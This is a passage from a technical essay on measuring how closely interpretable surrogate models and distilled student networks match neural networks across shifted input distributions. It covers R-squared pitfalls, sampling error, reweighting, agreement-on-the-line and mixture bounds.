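E[(g − y)²] = E[(f − y)²] + E[(g − f)²] + 2E[(f − y)(g − f)].

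The term E[(g − f)²] is the mean squared mismatch between the models, and it is the only one of these terms that R-squared against the network uses. The last term depends on whether the surrogate's predictions differ from the network's in the direction of the true values or away from them. Suppose the network predicts 4.0 for a block group and the surrogate predicts 3.5, a mismatch of 0.5. If the true value is 4.2, the surrogate's error is 0.7 and the network's is 0.2, but if the true value is 3.4, the surrogate's error is 0.1 and the network's is 0.6.

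In the highest group, the surrogate must have tended to differ from the network in the direction of the true value. One possible reason is that the dataset records every house value above $500,000 as $500,000, as Inria notes, and rich areas probably reach that limit often. If the network predicted $580,000 for an area recorded at $500,000 and the surrogate predicted $530,000, the surrogate would score better only because it extrapolated less steeply. Eshbaugh does not test this, but scoring the models again without the capped block groups would show how much it matters.

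The reversal is also less certain than the rise in the network's error. Eshbaugh gives the network's error in the highest group as 0.927 ± 0.069, where 0.069 is presumably the variation between training runs. The surrogate's advantage of 0.086 is not much larger than that, so it may not appear in every run. The increase in the network's error from 0.519 to 0.927 is far too large for that variation to explain.

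Fidelity and accuracy can also diverge even when the inputs don't shift. In the insurance example described earlier, the surrogate's fidelity was 0.92, but its R-squared against the true costs was 0.11 lower than that of a linear regression fitted directly to those costs.

The surrogate was less accurate than the network because it missed part of the network's output, but this doesn't explain why it was also less accurate than another linear formula. A least-squares fit depends on the target only through the target's average and its covariance with each input. If the network's errors had averaged zero and been uncorrelated with the inputs, a linear fit to the network's outputs would therefore have given the same formula as a fit to the true costs. The gap of 0.11 implies that the network's errors followed a linear pattern.

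If both formulas were exact least-squares fits for the population tested, the implied pattern would account for 0.11 of the 0.13 share of variance that the network failed to explain. Adding a simple linear correction would then raise the network's R-squared from 0.87 to 0.98. Such an easy improvement seems unlikely, so part of the surrogate's poor result may come from a small test sample or from differences in how Eshbaugh fitted the two formulas.

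### Whether the surrogate got worse at low incomes

Eshbaugh attributes the fidelity of 0.289 in the lowest group to the network's highly nonlinear behaviour there. But R-squared is one minus the ratio of the mean squared mismatch to the variance of the network's outputs, so it can fall without the mismatch growing if that variance shrinks. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Mean squared mismatch | Variance of the network's outputs | Fidelity |
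|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 0.213 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

In the second row, the surrogate's predictions are as close to the network's as in the first, but the network's predictions vary less. In the third, that variation is unchanged, but the mismatch between the surrogate and the network has more than doubled. Both rows have the same fidelity score.

Statisticians have long made this criticism of R-squared. Shalizi (2012), in *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed*, considers an outcome that equals a linear function of one input, with slope b, plus unrelated noise. If v is the variance of the input and s the variance of the noise, then even the correct formula has

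R² = b²v / (b²v + s).

As v shrinks, R-squared approaches zero, even though the formula predicts each outcome as precisely as before. The same equation applies to a linear surrogate if s is the mean squared mismatch, provided the mismatch averages zero and is uncorrelated with the surrogate's output. With s = 0.10, fidelity falls from 0.67 to 0.29 when b²v falls from 0.20 to 0.04, as in the first two rows of the table. b²v falls by this much if the input's standard deviation drops to 45% of its original value.

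The University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* demonstrates the effect with simulated data. A regression had an R-squared of 0.94 when the input ranged from 1 to 10, but 0.15 when the input ranged from 1 to 2 with the same noise. The mean squared error was 0.647 in both cases.

The network's predictions could easily have a small spread in the lowest-income group. The income distribution has a long tail at the top, so the lowest 10% of block groups probably cover a much narrower range of incomes than the highest 10%. Income is one of the most useful predictors of house values in these data, and a network that relies on it would then give more similar predictions for the lowest 10% than for the highest 10%.

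Eshbaugh's published results do not show which explanation is right, because they include neither the mismatch nor the variance of the network's outputs for each group. The errors on Eshbaugh's conference poster only set limits on the mismatch. The root-mean-square mismatch between two models is at least the difference between their errors and at most the sum, so it lies between 0.199 and 1.237 in the middle group and between 0.128 and 1.224 in the lowest. It could therefore be much larger or much smaller in the lowest group than in the middle one.

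If we assume that the last term in the equation for squared errors is zero, we can roughly estimate the mean squared mismatch as the difference between the two models' squared errors, which is 0.246 in the middle income group and 0.157 in the lowest. Combining these figures with the fidelity scores gives a variance for the network's outputs of 0.71 in the middle group and 0.22 in the lowest. On this estimate, the surrogate was closer to the network in the lowest group than in the middle one, and fidelity fell only because the variance shrank by a larger proportion than the mismatch.

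The assumption is reasonable for the middle group, since a well-trained network's errors on familiar data should be almost unrelated to anything calculated from the inputs. It is much less safe for the lowest group, which the network never saw in training. It cannot hold for the highest group, because it would make the mean squared mismatch negative. The estimate makes a smaller spread a plausible explanation, but only the missing figures could confirm it.

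The spread also affects how to read the stable score in the highest group. A fidelity of 0.675 means that the mean squared mismatch was 32.5% of the variance of the network's outputs. If that variance was twice as large in the highest group as in the middle, the mean squared mismatch was about 1.9 times as large, even though fidelity was slightly higher. An analyst could not tell from these scores whether the surrogate's predictions stayed within $50,000 of the network's.

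Even if the mismatch did grow at low incomes, the network may not be highly nonlinear there. Eshbaugh fitted the surrogate in the middle group, and the network could follow a different straight line at low incomes. In another of Eshbaugh's experiments, a network learned the function x·sin(x) for x between −4 and 4. A linear surrogate had a fidelity of about zero because the function is symmetric around zero, so the best single line is flat. But a new line fitted only between 2.5 and 4 would match the function with an R-squared of about 0.99. Fitting a new line to the network's outputs in the lowest-income group would show whether the network is nonlinear there or just has a different slope.

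### Networks distilled into other networks

A linear formula is often too simple to match a network exactly. Knowledge distillation removes that limit by training one network, called the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, called the teacher. Students are usually no easier to understand than their teachers, so they are not surrogates in the usual sense, but they show how hard it can be to achieve high fidelity even when an exact match is possible.

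In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained students with the same architecture as their teachers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A student could have matched its teacher perfectly by learning the same weights, but the two agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 artificial images from a generator trained on the same photographs.

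Adding these images increased the student's agreement with its teacher but reduced the student's accuracy. With only the original photographs, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if the two sometimes disagree. Matching the teacher more closely brought the student's accuracy down towards the teacher's. When the teacher was instead a group of three networks, which is more accurate than a single student, adding images raised both agreement and accuracy.

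Stanton and colleagues found high agreement on an easier task. They trained a small teacher on 200 images of handwritten digits, then trained its student on a far larger set of images that the teacher had labelled. The student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images.

Two models can agree without one being trained to match the other. If one is 75% accurate and the other 95%, both must be right, and so agree, on at least 70% of inputs. To measure this effect, Stanton and colleagues also distilled students from a different teacher and compared them with the original teacher. These students often agreed with it nearly as much as its own students did. Much of the agreement on CIFAR-100 therefore came from student and teacher both being accurate, and it could disappear on a shifted distribution where they are not.

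A larger student did not help much, and the problem also appeared with another type of image network, on a larger image collection and on film reviews. Giving students more varied images helped only slightly. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best method, which blends pairs of images, reached 86% agreement, versus 84.5% with ordinary crops and flips. Training on random noise or unrelated images reduced agreement on ordinary test images, so training a copy on a network's outputs for unusual inputs can make it worse on the usual inputs it previously matched well.

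The main obstacle was training. The student matched its teacher on only 95% of its training images when these included the 50,000 artificial ones. In a simpler test with smaller networks, Stanton and colleagues trained the student for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300, but agreement on the training images rose only from 79% to 83%. They then started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. The student reached nearly 100% agreement when the teacher's share of the blend was 37.5%, but settled on a different and worse solution when it was 25% or less. A low fidelity score can therefore mean that training failed to find a good copy, even though one exists.

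Later work partly revises the view that fidelity contributes little to a student's accuracy. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students only part of the data used to train their teachers. On CIFAR-100, a student trained on 10% of the data was 35% accurate when it learned from the true labels and 61% accurate when it learned from the teacher's outputs for the same images. With all the data, distillation added only about two percentage points.

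Across dataset sizes, the students whose accuracy improved most with distillation also had the largest increases in agreement with the teacher, though none matched it perfectly. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest that matching the teacher may cause much of the improvement. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a student that becomes more accurate for any reason will usually agree more often with an accurate teacher. Comparing each student with one distilled from a different teacher, as Stanton and colleagues did, would help separate these two explanations.

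For language models, a student's agreement with its teacher seems to be a poor guide to how well distillation works. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled teachers with up to 14 billion parameters into smaller students. Distillation improved the average score of the smallest student (0.5 billion parameters) on mathematical problems by 10.4%. But across students, agreement had either no clear correlation with performance or a negative one. The strongest correlation was −0.63, on a set of arithmetic word problems.

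It is unclear whether students did better by departing from their teachers. The paper correlates agreement with a quantity it labels "student performance", but it describes that quantity in a similar table about model size as the improvement from distillation. If the same is true here, the negative correlation could reflect differences between small and large students, since small ones improved most. A negative correlation between agreement and accuracy itself would be surprising wherever the teacher is usually right, because most correct answers would then match the teacher's.

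Ramesh and colleagues also compared the reasoning that students and teachers wrote out before answering, using a score based on shared sequences of words. On the mathematical tests, this score's correlation with student performance ranged from −0.25 to 0.01 and was never statistically significant. A student can therefore improve without writing reasoning more like its teacher's. It is harder to tell whether the student solves the problems differently, because two models can describe the same calculation in different words.

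## Designing and reading a test over several distributions

In several of the cases above, researchers had a network, a surrogate and inputs from a new distribution, but did not report how often the two models matched on those inputs. Counting the matches takes little computation. It is harder to choose inputs that suit the surrogate's purpose and to judge how much the results prove.

### Choosing the inputs

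A tester should first write down what people will use the surrogate for, because the use determines which inputs matter.

| Use of the surrogate | Inputs to test |
|---|---|
| Explaining decisions that the network makes | Inputs the network will receive |
| Replacing the network as a controller | States reached with the surrogate in control |
| Explaining the network's mistakes | Inputs with known answers that the network gets wrong |
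| Checking whether the network depends on a certain feature | Pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature |

The test needs a separate sample from each condition in which the surrogate will be used, such as each hospital, year or type of traffic. It also needs a held-out sample from the training distribution, which the two-state bail test lacked.

Related inputs should stay on the same side of the split between fitting and testing. The mathematics questions for language models in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) came from templates at three difficulty levels, all based on the same 100 original problems. Qiu first split the templates separately at each level, and at least 28 of the roughly 35 original problems behind one set also appeared in the other at a different level. Splitting by original problem removed the overlap. For surrogates, the same rule would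 keep together all of one patient's visits or all the packets in one connection.

Real samples may not separate features that usually occur together, so the test should also include synthetic changes. Changing a feature that the surrogate uses can reveal that the network does not depend on it, as happened with the three bytes in the VPN data. Changing a feature that the surrogate ignores can't change the surrogate's output, so if the two models agreed before, any change in the network's output is a new disagreement. Values copied from other real inputs are a good choice because they are less likely to produce an input that could never occur.

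### When the training data are missing

Generated inputs are a poor substitute for real ones. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) trained networks on eight datasets, mostly from banking and medicine. They extracted decision trees by querying each network with 10,000 generated inputs. They tried three ways of generating the inputs, and the trees' average fidelity on real test data ranged from 60% to 73%.

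One tree, extracted from a network that predicts credit-card default, matched the network on 82.7% of the generated inputs but on only 25.3% of real clients. Its first split was on whether a payment six months earlier had exceeded 373,000. Only 6 of the 30,000 real clients had paid that much, and nearly all the others ended up in a single leaf that predicts default. This tree was unusually bad, since fidelity on real clients averaged 69% over ten trials with the same way of generating inputs, with a standard deviation of 18 points. But nobody could have told from its score on generated inputs that it was one of the bad ones.

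Marton and colleagues avoid querying the network by training a second network, called an I-Net, to take the first network's weights as input and output a tree. The I-Net's training examples are networks fitted to artificial data, so the researchers know which inputs to use when scoring each tree. On eight real datasets, the I-Net's trees had an average fidelity of 86%, although trees from generated queries did better on two. The method still depends on a guess about what real data look like. When they used an earlier, narrower way of generating the artificial data, average fidelity fell to 51%.

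Even a small real sample would be enough to detect a failure as large as the one on credit-card default. With 100 real clients, the margin of error around 25% is about 9 points, far less than the gap between 25% and 83%.

### Scores and baselines

The basic results of the test are a fidelity score for each distribution and the lowest of these scores, the worst-case fidelity. Each score needs a baseline, the score of a surrogate that always gives the network's most common answer on that distribution.

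In the credit-card example, the bad tree predicted default for all but 7 clients and matched the network on 25.3% of clients, so the network must predict default for about a quarter of them. Always predicting "no default" would match the network about 75% of the time. The I-Net's tree for the same network scored 75.8%, which is three times the bad tree's score but barely above that baseline.

If F is fidelity and B is the baseline, then

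(F − B) / (1 − B)

is the share of the possible improvement over a constant answer that the surrogate achieves. For the I-Net's credit-card tree it is about 4%. On one set of breast-cancer data, the I-Net's tree did far better. Three other surrogates all scored exactly 31.88% there, which suggests that each gave the same answer for every patient, and the opposite constant answer would score 68.12%. The I-Net's tree scored 97.1%, or about 91% of the possible improvement.

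A stricter baseline is a model of the same type as the surrogate, fitted to the true answers without using the network. If this model matches the network almost as often as the surrogate does, fitting the surrogate to the network has added little. Models can share mistakes without one copying the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On one collection with three wrong options per question, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time, but 97.5% of pairs matched more often.

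Here is how the results might look for a network that flags high-risk patients. The figures are invented, with 1,000 patients in each sample.

| Sample | Fidelity | 95% interval | Constant answer | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, held out | 95% | 93.5% to 96.2% | 88% | 58% |
| Second hospital | 91% | 89.1% to 92.6% | 70% | 70% |
| First hospital, a year later | 94% | 92.4% to 95.3% | 93% | 14% |

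The pooled fidelity of 93.3% does not show two problems. The surrogate disagrees with the network most often at the second hospital. At the first hospital a year later, it does little better than always giving the same answer, although its fidelity has fallen by only one percentage point.

Averages can also hide a reversal. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 classifiers on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Classifiers that were more accurate on familiar X-rays were usually more accurate on the new ones too, with a correlation of 0.86. But when the researchers searched for a subset with the opposite pattern, they found one containing 55,000 of the 71,433 new images, with a correlation of −0.60. The reversal also held for classifiers that weren't used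 to choose the subset. These results concern accuracy, but the same could happen with fidelity, so the surrogate with the higher average could be the worse match for most patients.

### Sampling error

For n independent inputs, the standard error of a measured fidelity F is

√(F(1 − F) / n).

The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. At 95% agreement on 1,000 inputs, it is 1.4 percentage points either way. The margin for the difference between two such samples is 1.9 points, so a measured drop of one point could easily be due to chance.

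When the models agree on every input, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval for small tests. The table above uses Wilson intervals. For 20 matches out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%.

For a test that finds no disagreement in n inputs, the limit of about 3/n given earlier approximates the exact 95% limit on the rate of disagreement,

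1 − 0.05^(1/n),

a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* applies to side effects in clinical trials. For 3,000 inputs the limit is 0.1%. A network that handles a million inputs a day could therefore disagree with its surrogate on 1,000 of them every day, even though a test of 3,000 found no disagreement.

These formulas assume independent inputs, but many inputs may come from one patient, machine or viewing session, and the surrogate may match the network well on all of them or poorly on all of them. Qiu measured the effect of such grouping on estimates of a language model's accuracy. The standard deviation of the score between repeated draws was 2.7 points with 100 mathematics problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 10 problems from each of 10 templates.

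If each source supplies m inputs and results from the same source have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose 1,000 video chunks come from 20 sessions of 50 chunks each, and chunks within a session have a correlation of 0.1. The margin grows by a factor of 2.4, from 1.4 points to 3.3 points. Qiu found that this formula underestimated the growth by 13% to 21% on the mathematics problems, because it ignores that the templates were drawn from a small pool.

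More inputs from the same few sources can't show how much fidelity varies between sources. Qiu also tested programming agents on sets of 40 tasks and calculated intervals by resampling whole software repositories within each set. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories, and never when they came from one. Similarly, a test at one new hospital can measure fidelity there very precisely but can't show how much fidelity would differ at another.

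The lowest of several measured scores tends to underestimate the true fidelity on its distribution, because it is often lowest partly by chance. If the true fidelity were 95% on each of ten distributions, the lowest score from samples of 1,000 would average about 93.9%. Retesting the lowest-scoring distribution on fresh inputs removes this bias.

### Reweighting old inputs

Sometimes a tester has old results but can't query the network again, for example because its owner has withdrawn it. If the tester knows how the mix of inputs has changed, the old results can still provide an estimate. Let P be the old distribution and Q the new one, and let m(x) be 1 if the models match on x and 0 otherwise. Then

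F(Q) = E[ w(x) m(x) ], for x drawn from P, where w(x) = Q(x) / P(x).

Inputs that have become more common get more weight, and inputs that have become rarer get less. The cost is precision, because a few inputs may carry most of the weight. Statisticians describe the loss with the effective sample size, the number of inputs drawn directly from Q that would give an equally precise estimate. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, examine the usual approximation,

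(Σw)² / Σw².

Take the earlier example in which region B grows from 5% of inputs to 50%. Of 1,000 old inputs, 950 come from region A and get a weight of 0.50/0.95 = 0.526 each. The other 50 come from B and get a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10 each. The effective sample size is then

1,000² / (950 × 0.526² + 50 × 10²) = 190.

So the 1,000 old inputs are worth about 190 new ones. Half of the estimate depends on just 50 inputs.

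Elvira and colleagues object that the approximation ignores the quantity being estimated. In the example, agreement is 0.99 in A and 0.40 in B, and the approximation gives 190, as it would if the two rates were swapped. A direct calculation for these sample sizes gives about 176 with the original rates. With the rates swapped, the 50 inputs from B would nearly all be matches and would add little uncertainty, so the old data would give as precise an estimate as about 1,880 new inputs drawn at random, more than the number of inputs actually collected.

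Reweighting quickly becomes impractical when many features change. If the means of 100 independent, normally distributed features each shift by a fifth of a standard deviation, 1,000 reweighted old inputs are about as informative as 18 new ones. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) recommends using fewer features to raise the effective sample size. *Mandoline* (2021) describes a related method that calculates weights from groups of inputs that users define and expect to become more or less common. Both approaches can miss a change in features or groups that the tester leaves out. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of input that never appeared in the old data.

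### Whether familiar agreement predicts shifted agreement

It would be convenient if fidelity on familiar data predicted fidelity on shifted data. Something like this often holds between neural networks. In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), the researchers took hundreds of image classifiers and measured how often pairs of them gave the same answer on familiar and on shifted images. On six of the eight main shifts, the pairs lay close to a line:

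Φ⁻¹(agreement on shifted data) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b.

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0 and 1. For photographs with artificial fog, a was 0.870 and b was −0.239, so a pair that agreed on 95% of ordinary photographs should agree on about 88% of foggy ones.

The networks' accuracy followed almost the same line. Measuring agreement does not require true answers, so Baek and colleagues could use it to predict accuracy on unlabelled data. Their predictions had an average error of between 0.3 and 3.9 points on shifts where the linear pattern held. The average error was about 5 points on the two shifts where it did not, which were tissue images from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different cameras.

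*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) later proved that, for a simplified type of network, whether the line appears depends on which random choices the two models share and how many parameters they have. Even when it appears, it can have a different intercept from the line for errors.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model. The agreement line matched the accuracy line reliably only when each network's final layer started from different random values. When the networks differed only in the order or selection of their training data, they agreed almost as often on shifted data as on familiar data, although their accuracy fell more.

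The match between agreement and accuracy also seems specific to neural networks. Baek and colleagues tested other types of model, including random forests, and found that agreement sometimes followed a line, but not the same one as accuracy. They compared models only with others of the same type, so their results do not cover a network paired with a tree.

There is good reason to doubt that such pairs follow a line. In the earlier example with two perfectly correlated features, both trees have a fidelity of 1 on familiar data, but once the features become independent, one scores 0.5 and the other scores 1. No formula that uses only fidelity on familiar data can predict both results. Standard benchmarks may also make the line look more dependable than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many of them leave out the changes in misleading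 correlations that do the most harm.

The line would save little work in measuring fidelity. Estimating the line requires running several models on shifted inputs, and a tester who has those inputs can measure fidelity directly by running the network and the surrogate on them.

### What the results guarantee for mixtures

One firm conclusion does follow from testing several distributions. Suppose fidelity is at least 1 − e on each of D₁, …, Dₖ. Let Q be any mixture of them, so that an input from Q comes from Dᵢ with probability λᵢ, and these probabilities add up to 1. Then

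F(Q) = λ₁F(D₁) + … + λₖF(Dₖ) ≥ (λ₁ + … + λₖ)(1 − e) = 1 − e.

If a surrogate matches the network on at least 91% of patients at each of two hospitals, it matches on at least 91% of any combined group, whatever share each hospital contributes. The lowest fidelity across the tested distributions is therefore also the lowest across all their mixtures.

The same lower limit holds for R-squared. If the mean squared mismatch is at most e times the variance of the network's outputs in each distribution, it is also at most e times the variance in the mixture, because the mixture's variance is never smaller than the average of the separate variances. But R-squared can be much higher on the mixture than on any of its parts, so pooling can make a poor surrogate look good. Suppose that in each of two distributions the mean squared mismatch is 0.10 and the variance is 0.14, so R-squared is 0.29. If the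 network's average output differs by 2 between the distributions, an equal mixture has a variance of 1.14 and an R-squared of 0.91, although the mean squared mismatch is still 0.10.

The proof assumes that the true fidelities are known. When they are estimated from samples, all k lower limits must hold at once, so each needs a higher confidence level. For example, if a tester finds no disagreement in 3,000 inputs from each of ten distributions, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate of disagreement is at most about 0.18% on every one of the ten and on every mixture of them.

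A mixture combines whole tested distributions without changing the proportions within any of them. Patients from one ward are not a mixture of the patients of two whole hospitals, and next year's patients may not be either. For a group that makes up a share s of a tested distribution, the rate of disagreement can be as high as e/s. With e = 0.05, a ward with 10% of the patients could have a fidelity of only 50%. The result gives no bound for inputs unlike any in the tested distributions. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) similarly treats new domains that are mixtures of known ones as a special case, and analyses a more general setting.

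### Matching outputs and matching computation

Even perfect fidelity on every distribution would not prove that the surrogate and the network compute their answers the same way. One program can add the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. They return the same result for every n, so you can't tell them apart by testing their outputs.

Changing the inputs can answer the narrower question of whether the surrogate and the network depend on the same features. If a tester changes one feature and keeps the others fixed, the outputs show whether each model depends on that feature for those inputs. This test can rule out a surrogate that uses one of two correlated features when the network uses the other.

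The tester should report fidelity on the changed inputs and also how many of the network's changes in answer the surrogate reproduces. Suppose the network and the surrogate give the same yes-or-no answers for 1,000 defendants, and the tester then changes one feature for all of them. Each model's answer changes for 80 people, but only 10 people are in both groups. The models therefore disagree on 70 + 70 = 140 people, and fidelity is 86%. Yet the surrogate reproduced only 10 of the network's 80 changes, or 12.5%, so it is a poor predictor of the feature's effect on the network.

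Small changes to an input can also make two models disagree. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (Lamb, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) studied networks trained to copy other networks. In one example, a network and its copy both classified an image of a handwritten digit as a 3 with similar confidence. After a slight change to the image, the original network still classified it as a 3, but the copy classified it as an 8.

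Lamb and colleagues define faithfulness over a neighbourhood instead of at a single input. A copy is faithful around an input if its confidence and the original network's differ by at most δ for every change to that input up to size ε. Searching for the largest difference gives a lower limit on δ, and a separate calculation gives an upper limit. Only the upper limit is a guarantee, and it applies only to that neighbourhood.

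All these tests compare outputs. They can show that two models respond to the same features in the same way, but the two addition programs would pass them all despite working differently. To compare the computations themselves, researchers have to intervene inside the network, as Huang and colleagues did when they copied an internal value from one prompt to another. For a surrogate, they would first have to say which of the network's internal values correspond to the surrogate's steps. A decision tree fitted only to the network's outputs doesn't provide that correspondence.
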